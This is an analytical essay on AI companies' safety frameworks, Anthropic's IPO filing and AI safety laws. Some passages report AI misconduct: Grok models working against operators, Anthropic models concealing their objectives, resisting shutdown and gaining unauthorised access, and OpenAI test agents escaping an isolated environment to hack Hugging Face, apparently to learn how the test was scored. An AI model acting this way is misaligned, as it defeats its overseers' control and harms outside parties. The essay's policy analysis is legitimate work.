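The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the limit applied "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case", so xAI could not excuse a model by saying it was meant for coding. xAI had not replied when the author reposted the piece on a newsletter a week later.

The post's larger complaint was that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This is probably a little too strong. Honesty under pressure matters because people will struggle to supervise a model if they cannot believe what it reports about its own work. But a MASK score can be misleading, because an obedient model will do badly if the scenario tells it to lie, and a model with hidden aims could do well if it recognises the test. xAI admitted in the framework that a model might behave differently if it could tell it was being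 tested.

xAI's own explanations for its scores support the critic. It blamed Grok Code Fast 1's high rate partly on training the model to answer most requests. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it thought that the much lower rate of 27% might be due to better instruction-following. Both are explanations of how the model responds to requests. Neither tells us much about whether it has aims of its own.

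### What happened to the limit under SpaceX

On 30 December 2025 xAI issued a version of the framework to comply with California's AI safety act. This version kept the limit of one in two and repeated a plan, first announced four months earlier, to add thresholds for other benchmarks (xAI, 2025). That xAI kept the number suggests that fear of legal penalties is not the only reason developers are vague.

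SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The AI business now also uses the name SpaceXAI. Its new framework took effect on 30 June, without MASK or any other numerical limit on dishonesty. Instead, xAI (2026) compares each risk with a set of tiers and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The EU's code of practice, whose terms the framework borrows, calls for measurable tiers, but xAI's public document doesn't include them.

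The new framework is stronger in one respect. xAI now promises not to develop, sell or use a model unless it finds the risks acceptable, whereas the old limit applied only to deployment. It also promises a full assessment at least once a year and a margin of safety, which would have been useful for Grok 4.1. But xAI no longer publishes the threshold, and it still judges for itself whether a model is acceptable.

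xAI is unlikely to have dropped the numerical threshold to avoid failing it. Grok 4.20 had passed easily in April, and the models that followed would have passed by a huge margin. The share offering may have made the company's lawyers more cautious, or xAI may have rewritten the document to suit European regulators. The dates fit both explanations. If xAI had simply found the threshold inadequate, it could have published a stricter one or at least explained why it no longer wanted one, but the new framework does neither.

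SpaceXAI still reports MASK results but has changed the grading. Grok 4.5 came out in July, at first without a safety report, according to Park. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a lying rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is sensible because many of MASK's scenarios effectively call for role-play. But without a score for the same model under the old grading, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27% is due to greater honesty.

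SpaceXAI describes the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". A month later, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gave a rate of 1.90%, nearly three times as high. That is still very low, and the rise may not matter, but the company has published no rule for how large a rise would matter.

### Google DeepMind's levels of ability

Google DeepMind instead asked what a model would be able to do if it were untrustworthy. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, later added levels for instrumental reasoning, which means working out which steps would serve a goal. Those steps might include deceiving an overseer. The levels mark the point at which a model reasons well enough to undermine human control unless safeguards are added, and the company promises to add them in response.

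Like other capability thresholds, these levels measure what a model can do, not whether it is aligned, and a model can be capable of harm without being inclined to cause it. But once a model passes one of these levels, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to do much harm, and has to show that it is trustworthy or that safeguards would contain it.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its misalignment levels by what a model is able to do. But when Google DeepMind (2025) announced this version in September 2025, it described the levels as warnings for when a model "starts to think deceptively", which sounds like a change in behaviour. The company is also unusually frank about how little these levels commit it to. Most levels in the framework help define how much risk the company will accept, but those for misalignment do not, because they are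 "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The new version combines misalignment with the risks of AI that does machine learning research. There is a good argument for this, since a model that does much of a lab's research would have many chances to undermine it. But research ability is easier to measure than trustworthiness, so the combined category could end up being mostly about ability. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall, mainly because of other changes, but found the new section on governance thin and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

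This looks more like ignorance than evasion, because Google DeepMind didn't know where to set a limit on misalignment and warned readers not to treat its levels as one. The warning was honest, but without a limit, nobody could show that the company had broken its word on misalignment. Not knowing where to set a limit does less to excuse the weak governance.

### Whether a bad number is better than none

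Supporters of published thresholds can reply that critics can correct a poor number more easily than a vague sentence. xAI's record partly supports this. A blogger could quote two of the company's documents to show that it had exceeded its own limit, which nobody could do with a promise to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Publishing numbers also helped xAI find its own errors. In the Grok 4.1 report, it admitted that earlier tests of whether its models refused harmful requests had used only English prompts, although it had presented the results as covering several languages.

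However, these corrections improved the measurements but did not change the limit. It stayed at one in two for ten months, through a breach and a near miss, before xAI dropped it. The critic had the evidence but no way to make xAI act on it. A lenient limit can also do some harm, because a reader who sees that a model has passed may assume that the company has tested the model's alignment.

By April 2026 xAI had a better measure. It ran an audit that put Grok 4.20 in detailed scenarios and counted how often the model worked against the people in charge. The model acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant cases, down from 12% for Grok 4. These figures need careful interpretation because some scenarios involved an operator doing serious harm, such as deliberately flooding a village, and the model sometimes identified the scenario as a test. Still, working against the people in charge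 is much closer to what people mean by misalignment than making a false claim in a brochure. xAI never published a limit for these rates, and its reports on Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 include no such audit.

On balance the reply is right, because even this number exposed a breach that vaguer wording would have hidden. Ignorance about alignment can explain why xAI chose a poor test, but not why it set aside its own limit within a week.

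## What Anthropic told investors in its share offering

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its Form S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before an initial public offering (IPO). Investors who lose money can sue over errors and omissions in it. Companies mostly write their safety frameworks on their own terms, and readers who rely on one have no simple way to sue if it misleads them. The S-1 is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic will say when it can be sued for getting it wrong.

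### Warnings about its own models

A company uses the risk factors in its filing to tell investors what could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that they run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta wrote for its IPO.

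Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It said that misaligned systems might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement, and that AI models, including its own, had already behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, though it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

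In the passage most relevant to what evidence would show that alignment is too hard, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

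This partly supports the charitable explanation for vagueness, since it is hard to set a threshold for measurements you expect to become less reliable. But it also weakens the usual argument for waiting, that better measurement will later allow a better threshold. If Anthropic expects measurement to deteriorate, it has a reason to write the condition now. It could even use that deterioration as the condition, for example by promising to stop if its auditors could no longer find most of the flaws that colleagues had planted in a model.

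Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as a prosaic problem and tried to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that Anthropic said little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That is a fair complaint about the system, but risk factors are meant to warn people who might lose money on the shares. A promise to the public about when to stop would be unusual in an S-1, so its absence there proves less than its absence from a safety framework.

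### What the law rewards

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something material, making it misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, however careful it was. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

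Forecasts are especially awkward in an IPO. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies, but not those made in connection with an IPO. Where the Act applies, a plaintiff generally loses if the forecast came with meaningful warnings, or if he cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Forward-looking statements include plans as well as predictions, so a promise to stop training in certain circumstances would probably count. A company going public has to rely instead on an older doctrine from the courts, under which sufficiently specific warnings can excuse a forecast that turns out wrong.

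A company preparing to list therefore has good reason to give many warnings and few predictions. But a warning can also be misleading if it describes something as only a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, go ahead partly on that ground. That may be why Anthropic reported the four break-ins as facts.

It is less clear that the law discourages a stopping condition. If Anthropic had published one, later met it and stopped, investors would lose money, but the company could answer that it had warned them. It would be in more trouble if it had a firm internal stopping condition and had not disclosed it. Courts judge whether a possible event matters to investors by weighing both its probability and its size, so a rule that could halt the company's main source of growth would probably matter even if the chance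 of that happening were only a few per cent.

So if the filing omits such a rule, it is most likely because Anthropic doesn't have one. Karnofsky's private notes on pausing are not a company rule. Incentives may have discouraged Anthropic from adopting a rule, but they probably didn't lead it to hide one from investors.

Some evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits makes companies less specific. *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared managers' earnings forecasts in the United States with those in Canada, where shareholders were much less likely to sue. Canadian managers issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and covered periods further ahead. Other differences between the countries may have contributed. The study also covers only profits, which managers know how to measure, so it is not evidence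 about figures that nobody has worked out.

Now that Anthropic is listed, the 1995 protection generally covers its forecasts. If liability was the main reason the prospectus had no stopping condition, Anthropic should find it easier to publish one in a later annual report.

### A threshold that Anthropic may soon cross

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) examined the filing to find out who could make Anthropic miss a revenue target for the sake of safety. Anthropic said it makes decisions about developing and releasing models case by case. Before each release, a team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use based on its assessments.

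Sharma quotes no finding that would require Anthropic to do any of these things. He recommends that every AI company's board specify what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work restarts, which is roughly what his account of the filing lacks. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not carry out most of "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, unless the rest of the industry joined in. The exception was giving outside evaluators a place inside the company.

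Anthropic told investors about one precise threshold. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That definition refers to the doubled rate of progress in the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated AI research.

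Crossing the threshold would not by itself require a delay. Under the current policy, Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or its close competitors all have strong safety measures. The same sentence would have alarmed investors far more under the 2023 policy, which promised a pause. Anthropic dropped that promise eight months before it published the S-1. The timing was convenient, but there is no sign that bankers or lawyers asked for the change.

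The amendment also suggests one disadvantage of precision. Because Anthropic had defined accelerated progress, its lawyers could see that the definition might soon apply and that investors might want to know. Its policy contains no comparable definition of misalignment, so they had no equivalent threshold to report approaching. A company that sets a measurable alignment threshold may later have to warn its shareholders, in a document it can be sued over, that a model is close to failing it.

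According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The threshold it expects to cross is therefore also a commercial goal, whereas a threshold for judging alignment too hard would have no commercial benefit.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They could defend giving up profit for safety more easily than the directors of an ordinary company could. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that power over those directors depends on several kinds of shares, only one of which was for sale. The table follows the terms in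 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
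| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they could not easily use their votes to punish them for halting a model. They also could not force a halt. Sharma notes that to enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that stake until the case ends. For a company of Anthropic's size, that would tie up tens of billions of dollars.

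The trust looks like the most promising check on the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Kingston, a forum commenter who has followed the trust's powers, thought this only partly fulfilled the promise that the trust would elect a majority. Anthropic announced that the trust has also appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. He also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, although it would run the company once enough founders had left.

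The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on ordinary releases, and Sharma asks how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Anthropic could have answered that question without any progress in alignment science.

### What a stopping condition would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice and recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. It lost $104 billion over nine months, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, but this figure is misleading because most of the loss came from notes that Anthropic had to revalue as the company became more valuable. Its spending commitments are a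 more serious burden. By November they had reached about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

If the prospectus had contained the invented test for hidden goals and its promise to train nothing more capable after a failure, customers would probably have reacted first. About 250 of them had each spent over $10 million in the past year, and Mills reports that customers can cut their usage relatively quickly. Few would have left at once, since they would keep access to the existing models during a stop. But a bank choosing which AI to build its systems on might have signed a smaller contract, or kept a second supplier ready, as soon as it read the condition.

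Lenders and suppliers of computing would consider what happens if those customers do leave. Some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on others, force it to repay debt early and endanger its access to computers. If the $895.4 billion fell due evenly over twenty years, which it won't, Anthropic would owe about $45 billion a year. Its revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. If a long stop led customers to halve their spending, revenue would fall to $34 billion, not enough to cover the computing, let alone the staff. A lender who read the condition might therefore ask for a higher interest rate or a say in whether Anthropic stops.

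A short pause looks much more affordable. Anthropic's third-quarter operating costs were about $15.5 billion without the donation charge. If revenue halved to $8.5 billion and costs stayed the same, the company would lose about $7 billion a quarter, and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand would last more than four years. The offering brought in much more. Costs will rise as new data centres open, so the money would run out sooner, but Anthropic could easily pass Sharma's suggested test of modelling a 90-day delay. Halting a training run would also free computers to serve customers, at a time when Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity.

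If Anthropic published a condition for stopping, its share price would respond before anything had gone wrong. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion. Suppose investors thought there was a 1% chance of a long, self-imposed stop that would halve that value, and the published condition raised their estimate to 5%. The shares should then fall by 2% (4% × 50%), or about $29 billion. That is more than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, and shareholders would lose it even if the condition were never met.

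But investors might also think the condition made a disastrous accident less likely. If such an accident would halve the company's value, and the condition lowered the chance of one by the same four percentage points, the two effects would cancel out. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because no frontier company has tried such a condition.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares were listed on 19 November. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had given a price range of $70 to $78, but the final price was $83. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They closed at just over $97, on a day when worries about AI's prospects helped push US share indexes to seven-month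 lows.

Analysts were enthusiastic about the shares. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that the investment bank Needham recommended buying and set a target of $150. When the shares slipped below the offer price within a week, analysts saw a chance to buy, according to Chittum (2026) in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*. By 1 December the price was rising again. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) quotes an analyst at Baird who rated the company a buy and called it a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears".

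Investors had read a warning of human extinction and still paid more than Anthropic had planned to ask. Such a warning might hardly affect the price, because if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares do no worse than any others, and an investor gains nothing by selling them to buy shares in a supermarket. But if Anthropic alone decided to stop, its shareholders would lose money while Google's might gain. Markets therefore give a company much more reason to be vague about stopping than about extinction. Anthropic's shares did rise after Amodei postponed a training run, but that delay was short and came with no rule that might force a longer one.

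### Plainer words from staff

In September, about seven weeks before the filing became public, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". He had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, reports his view that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. After he resigned, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which raises the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word such a risk.

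Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, said the same month that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He treated current models as a separate matter. His statement is clearer than the passages on alignment quoted from the filing. An investor who reads that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" could reasonably assume that the company has a plan that might run into difficulties.

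Liability explains some of the difference. Unlike an employee's personal opinion, every sentence in the S-1 registration statement had to satisfy executives, lawyers and 22 underwriters. Companies preparing to list also have to be careful about what they say in public, since regulators can treat some remarks as improper attempts to sell the shares. Coxon had less to lose than the company because he had already given up his job.

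Employees still had financial reasons to keep quiet, since they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Their frankness is more credible as a result, and it suggests that disagreement within the company is real, although the filing acknowledged this only by saying that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization".

However, neither man is reported to have named a result that would show alignment to be too hard. Hubinger described the state of the company's planning, and Coxon judged that the risk was already unacceptable. If lawyers were the only obstacle, someone who had left might have said what that result would be. Nobody well known has done so, which is modest evidence that developers don't name one because they don't know what it would be, though lawyers are a more plausible explanation for the tone.

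### Whether warnings help sales

Some sceptics think AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. The State of AI makes a subtler version of this argument about Anthropic. It says that for five years, warning about existential risk had little downside for the company and set it apart from its rivals, and that the company became liable for its warnings only when it made them in a prospectus.

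Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, yet Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously. A LessWrong commenter doubted that such a figure would scare off customers, and was right. The company's reputation for safety also attracted Coxon, so warnings can help with recruitment.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic toned down its warnings to investors, although it would have had reason to make them vivid if they were mainly advertising. Some of the warnings would also make poor advertising. A customer might be impressed that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous, but a warning that the model may be hiding its objectives, and that the company is getting worse at checking, is a reason to buy from somebody else. Anthropic presumably included warnings like that because its lawyers thought it had to.

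The marketing theory does explain why a company might warn often without ever stating a condition for stopping. Vague talk of danger can make a product seem impressive with almost no commercial downside, but customers would learn from a stopping condition that the next version might never arrive. A company could fully believe its warnings while its sales team still preferred vague ones to a stopping condition.

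### Political costs

Anthropic also had reason to worry about governments. On 1 June 2026 it confidentially began the process of listing its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Eleven days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the new arrangement as licensing in practice. A company that has been through this may hesitate to publish a test that its next model could fail, because officials could use the result to force another withdrawal.

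Nolan lists possible nationalisation and a dispute with the Pentagon among the filing's political risks. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

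Anthropic had named two uses it would not allow, and it kept to those limits when the government threatened its business in the Pentagon dispute. This makes it less plausible that Anthropic avoids every commitment that could cost it money. But the dispute concerned what people may do with a model that obeys them, so the government was not punishing Anthropic for pessimism about alignment. The limits were easier to write than an alignment threshold, because a person can usually tell whether a weapon chooses its own targets. They were probably also easier to keep, since Anthropic could lose the government as a customer and go on training its next model.

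## Laws and lawsuits that hold companies to their own words

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. In November, the state and a group of nonprofits each filed a lawsuit quoting AI companies' public statements against them. A company deciding whether to put in writing when it would stop now has to consider how a prosecutor could use that statement.

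### Rules that companies write for themselves

California's law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a very large model and take in more than $500 million a year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its internal governance and the risk that a model used inside the company evades human oversight. But the company chooses the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one.

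New York's RAISE Act has much the same design. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the ban was removed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most large developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to comply.

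| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Define measurable risk tiers and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
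| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The European code comes closest to requiring companies to say what evidence would show that alignment is too hard. Every signatory must consider four risks, including loss of control. For each risk, the company must define tiers, explain which of them it would accept, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back or withdraw the model until it is. The code therefore requires something to observe, a threshold and a consequence. But the tiers mainly describe what a model can do, and the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can demand information, test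 a model and, in serious cases, order the company to withdraw it.

Companies also influenced how strict these laws are. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that its successor, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. So if SB 53 leaves companies free to be vague, that is partly because they lobbied for a weaker law.

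There is also a reasonable case for letting companies write the rules. Legislatures know less than developers about where to set an alignment threshold, and a test written into a statute could be obsolete before a court applied it. Anthropic's best tests changed too often for even its own board to approve them in advance. If the law requires companies to publish a plan, follow it and explain any changes, they can update the plan as the science improves.

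### Why a looser rule is safer

Suppose a company is choosing between two rules for its legal framework. The strict rule bars any release until an outside team has found at least 15 of 20 planted goals, and the loose rule bars any release until management is satisfied with the alignment testing. Both rules are legal. Over a year, there is perhaps a 10% chance that the company breaks the strict rule, through haste or a misunderstanding, and a 1% chance that anyone could prove it broke the loose one. If a proven breach costs $50 million in fines, lawyers and lost customers, the strict rule costs an average of $5 million a year and the loose one $0.5 million.

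Raising the fines makes this worse. If a breach cost $100 million, the gap between the two rules would grow from $4.5 million to $9 million, giving the company more reason to choose the loose one. In the earlier model, heavier penalties similarly made promises more credible but rarer.

California's fine is too small to have much effect alone. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so most of the $50 million would have to come from the other costs. A European fine of 3% would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's current revenue.

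A regulator can reverse the incentive by making vagueness expensive too. If there is a 30% chance that the regulator rejects the loose framework, causing a delay that costs $20 million, the loose rule costs an extra $6 million on average and is no longer the cheaper one. The European Commission has something like this power. A company whose tiers could not be measured would not be following the code, and would have to show another way that it met its duties. California's attorney general can act if a framework leaves out a required subject, but not just because its thresholds are lenient. New York's new office will report on developers every year, which may at least embarrass those with the vaguest frameworks.

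Anthropic goes further in its RSP, recommending that third parties across the industry decide which frontier developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic has not appointed a third party to judge its own arguments.

Some of SB 53's requirements push companies towards precision. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes committee amendments that made developers include capability thresholds in their frameworks. A company that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so it can't advertise a stricter policy than the one it follows.

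The ban on misleading statements may encourage vagueness as well as honesty. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and vague statements are hard to prove false. American courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", sales talk that no sensible person would rely on. A lawyer would therefore prefer "we take safety seriously" to "we monitor every test", even if both were true when made.

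### Two documents at Anthropic

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic (2026) says this framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice. In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it.

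Because of this separation, breaking the RSP is not automatically a breach of SB 53. Two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from the RSP. The timing looks suspicious, but the separation probably helped Anthropic less than it seems. If the RSP had been its legal framework, Anthropic could still have removed the promise by publishing its reasons, which it did anyway. But it could not have left the promise in the document and ignored it. The ban on misleading statements also covers what Anthropic says about the RSP.

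Anthropic's legal document under SB 53 covers more risks than its voluntary policy, the RSP. In the legal document, Anthropic says it sorts models into tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The RSP has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from the RSP, but SB 53 counts them among the possible causes of a catastrophe, so the law's minimum requirements kept them in the legal document.

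Anthropic's RSP defines a dramatic acceleration in AI research in detail and lists the situations in which the company would delay. Anthropic's description of its compliance framework mentions tiers, safeguards, the protection of model weights and incident response, but not a pause. OpenAI's legal framework adds loss of control as a risk but omits the promise to halt. At both companies, the law seems to have lengthened the list of risks without adding a promise to stop.

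The incentive explanation predicts roughly this, but it does not account for everything. The RSP's row on misaligned AI has no number either, although breaking a voluntary policy carries no fine. Anthropic deliberately kept the RSP separate from SB 53, so fear of that law can't be the reason the RSP is vague. The company says in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

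Voluntary and legally required documents also overlap. GovAI points out that Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53 requires companies to give the state every quarter. Companies such as Anthropic wrote the first frameworks, and legislators then made frameworks compulsory. A company that publishes a voluntary stopping condition today has to consider that legislators may make stopping conditions compulsory too.

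### The "ambiguous" rule for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) describes the arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

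OpenAI had classified the model as High for cybersecurity, the first it had put at that level. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed.

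OpenAI's defence depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, for which its framework sets no threshold. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a weaker predecessor had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

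Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that helped sponsor SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. He had an interest in seeing the law work, and OpenAI had an interest in the looser reading. But ambiguity was useful to OpenAI, because if the framework had said "any model rated High needs these safeguards, whatever its autonomy", the company would have had to apply them, delay the release or admit a breach.

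However, OpenAI got into this dispute partly by being cautious. It wrote in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but was treating it as High as a precaution. A company that waited for proof would not have triggered its own rule. Anthropic's old promise to pause gave it a similar reason not to declare a threshold crossed. A law that punishes companies for breaching their frameworks, but not for applying them slowly, adds to that reason.

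Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it at any time, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### California's case over Hugging Face

California did sue OpenAI, but over a different incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED, and initially did not name a culprit. METR, which later investigated for OpenAI, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was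 scored.

SB 53 did not cover the attack because it requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, calls that a mistake. In August OpenAI asked for the law to go further, although it had lobbied against it a year earlier. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors. A company that has already paid for monitoring loses little if the law requires its competitors to pay for it too.

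Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older and broader laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its models, acting unfairly by developing powerful models without matching safeguards, and creating a nuisance that endangers the public.

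Much of the case relies on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta argues that OpenAI could foresee the attack because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI had also assured people that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Bonta calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

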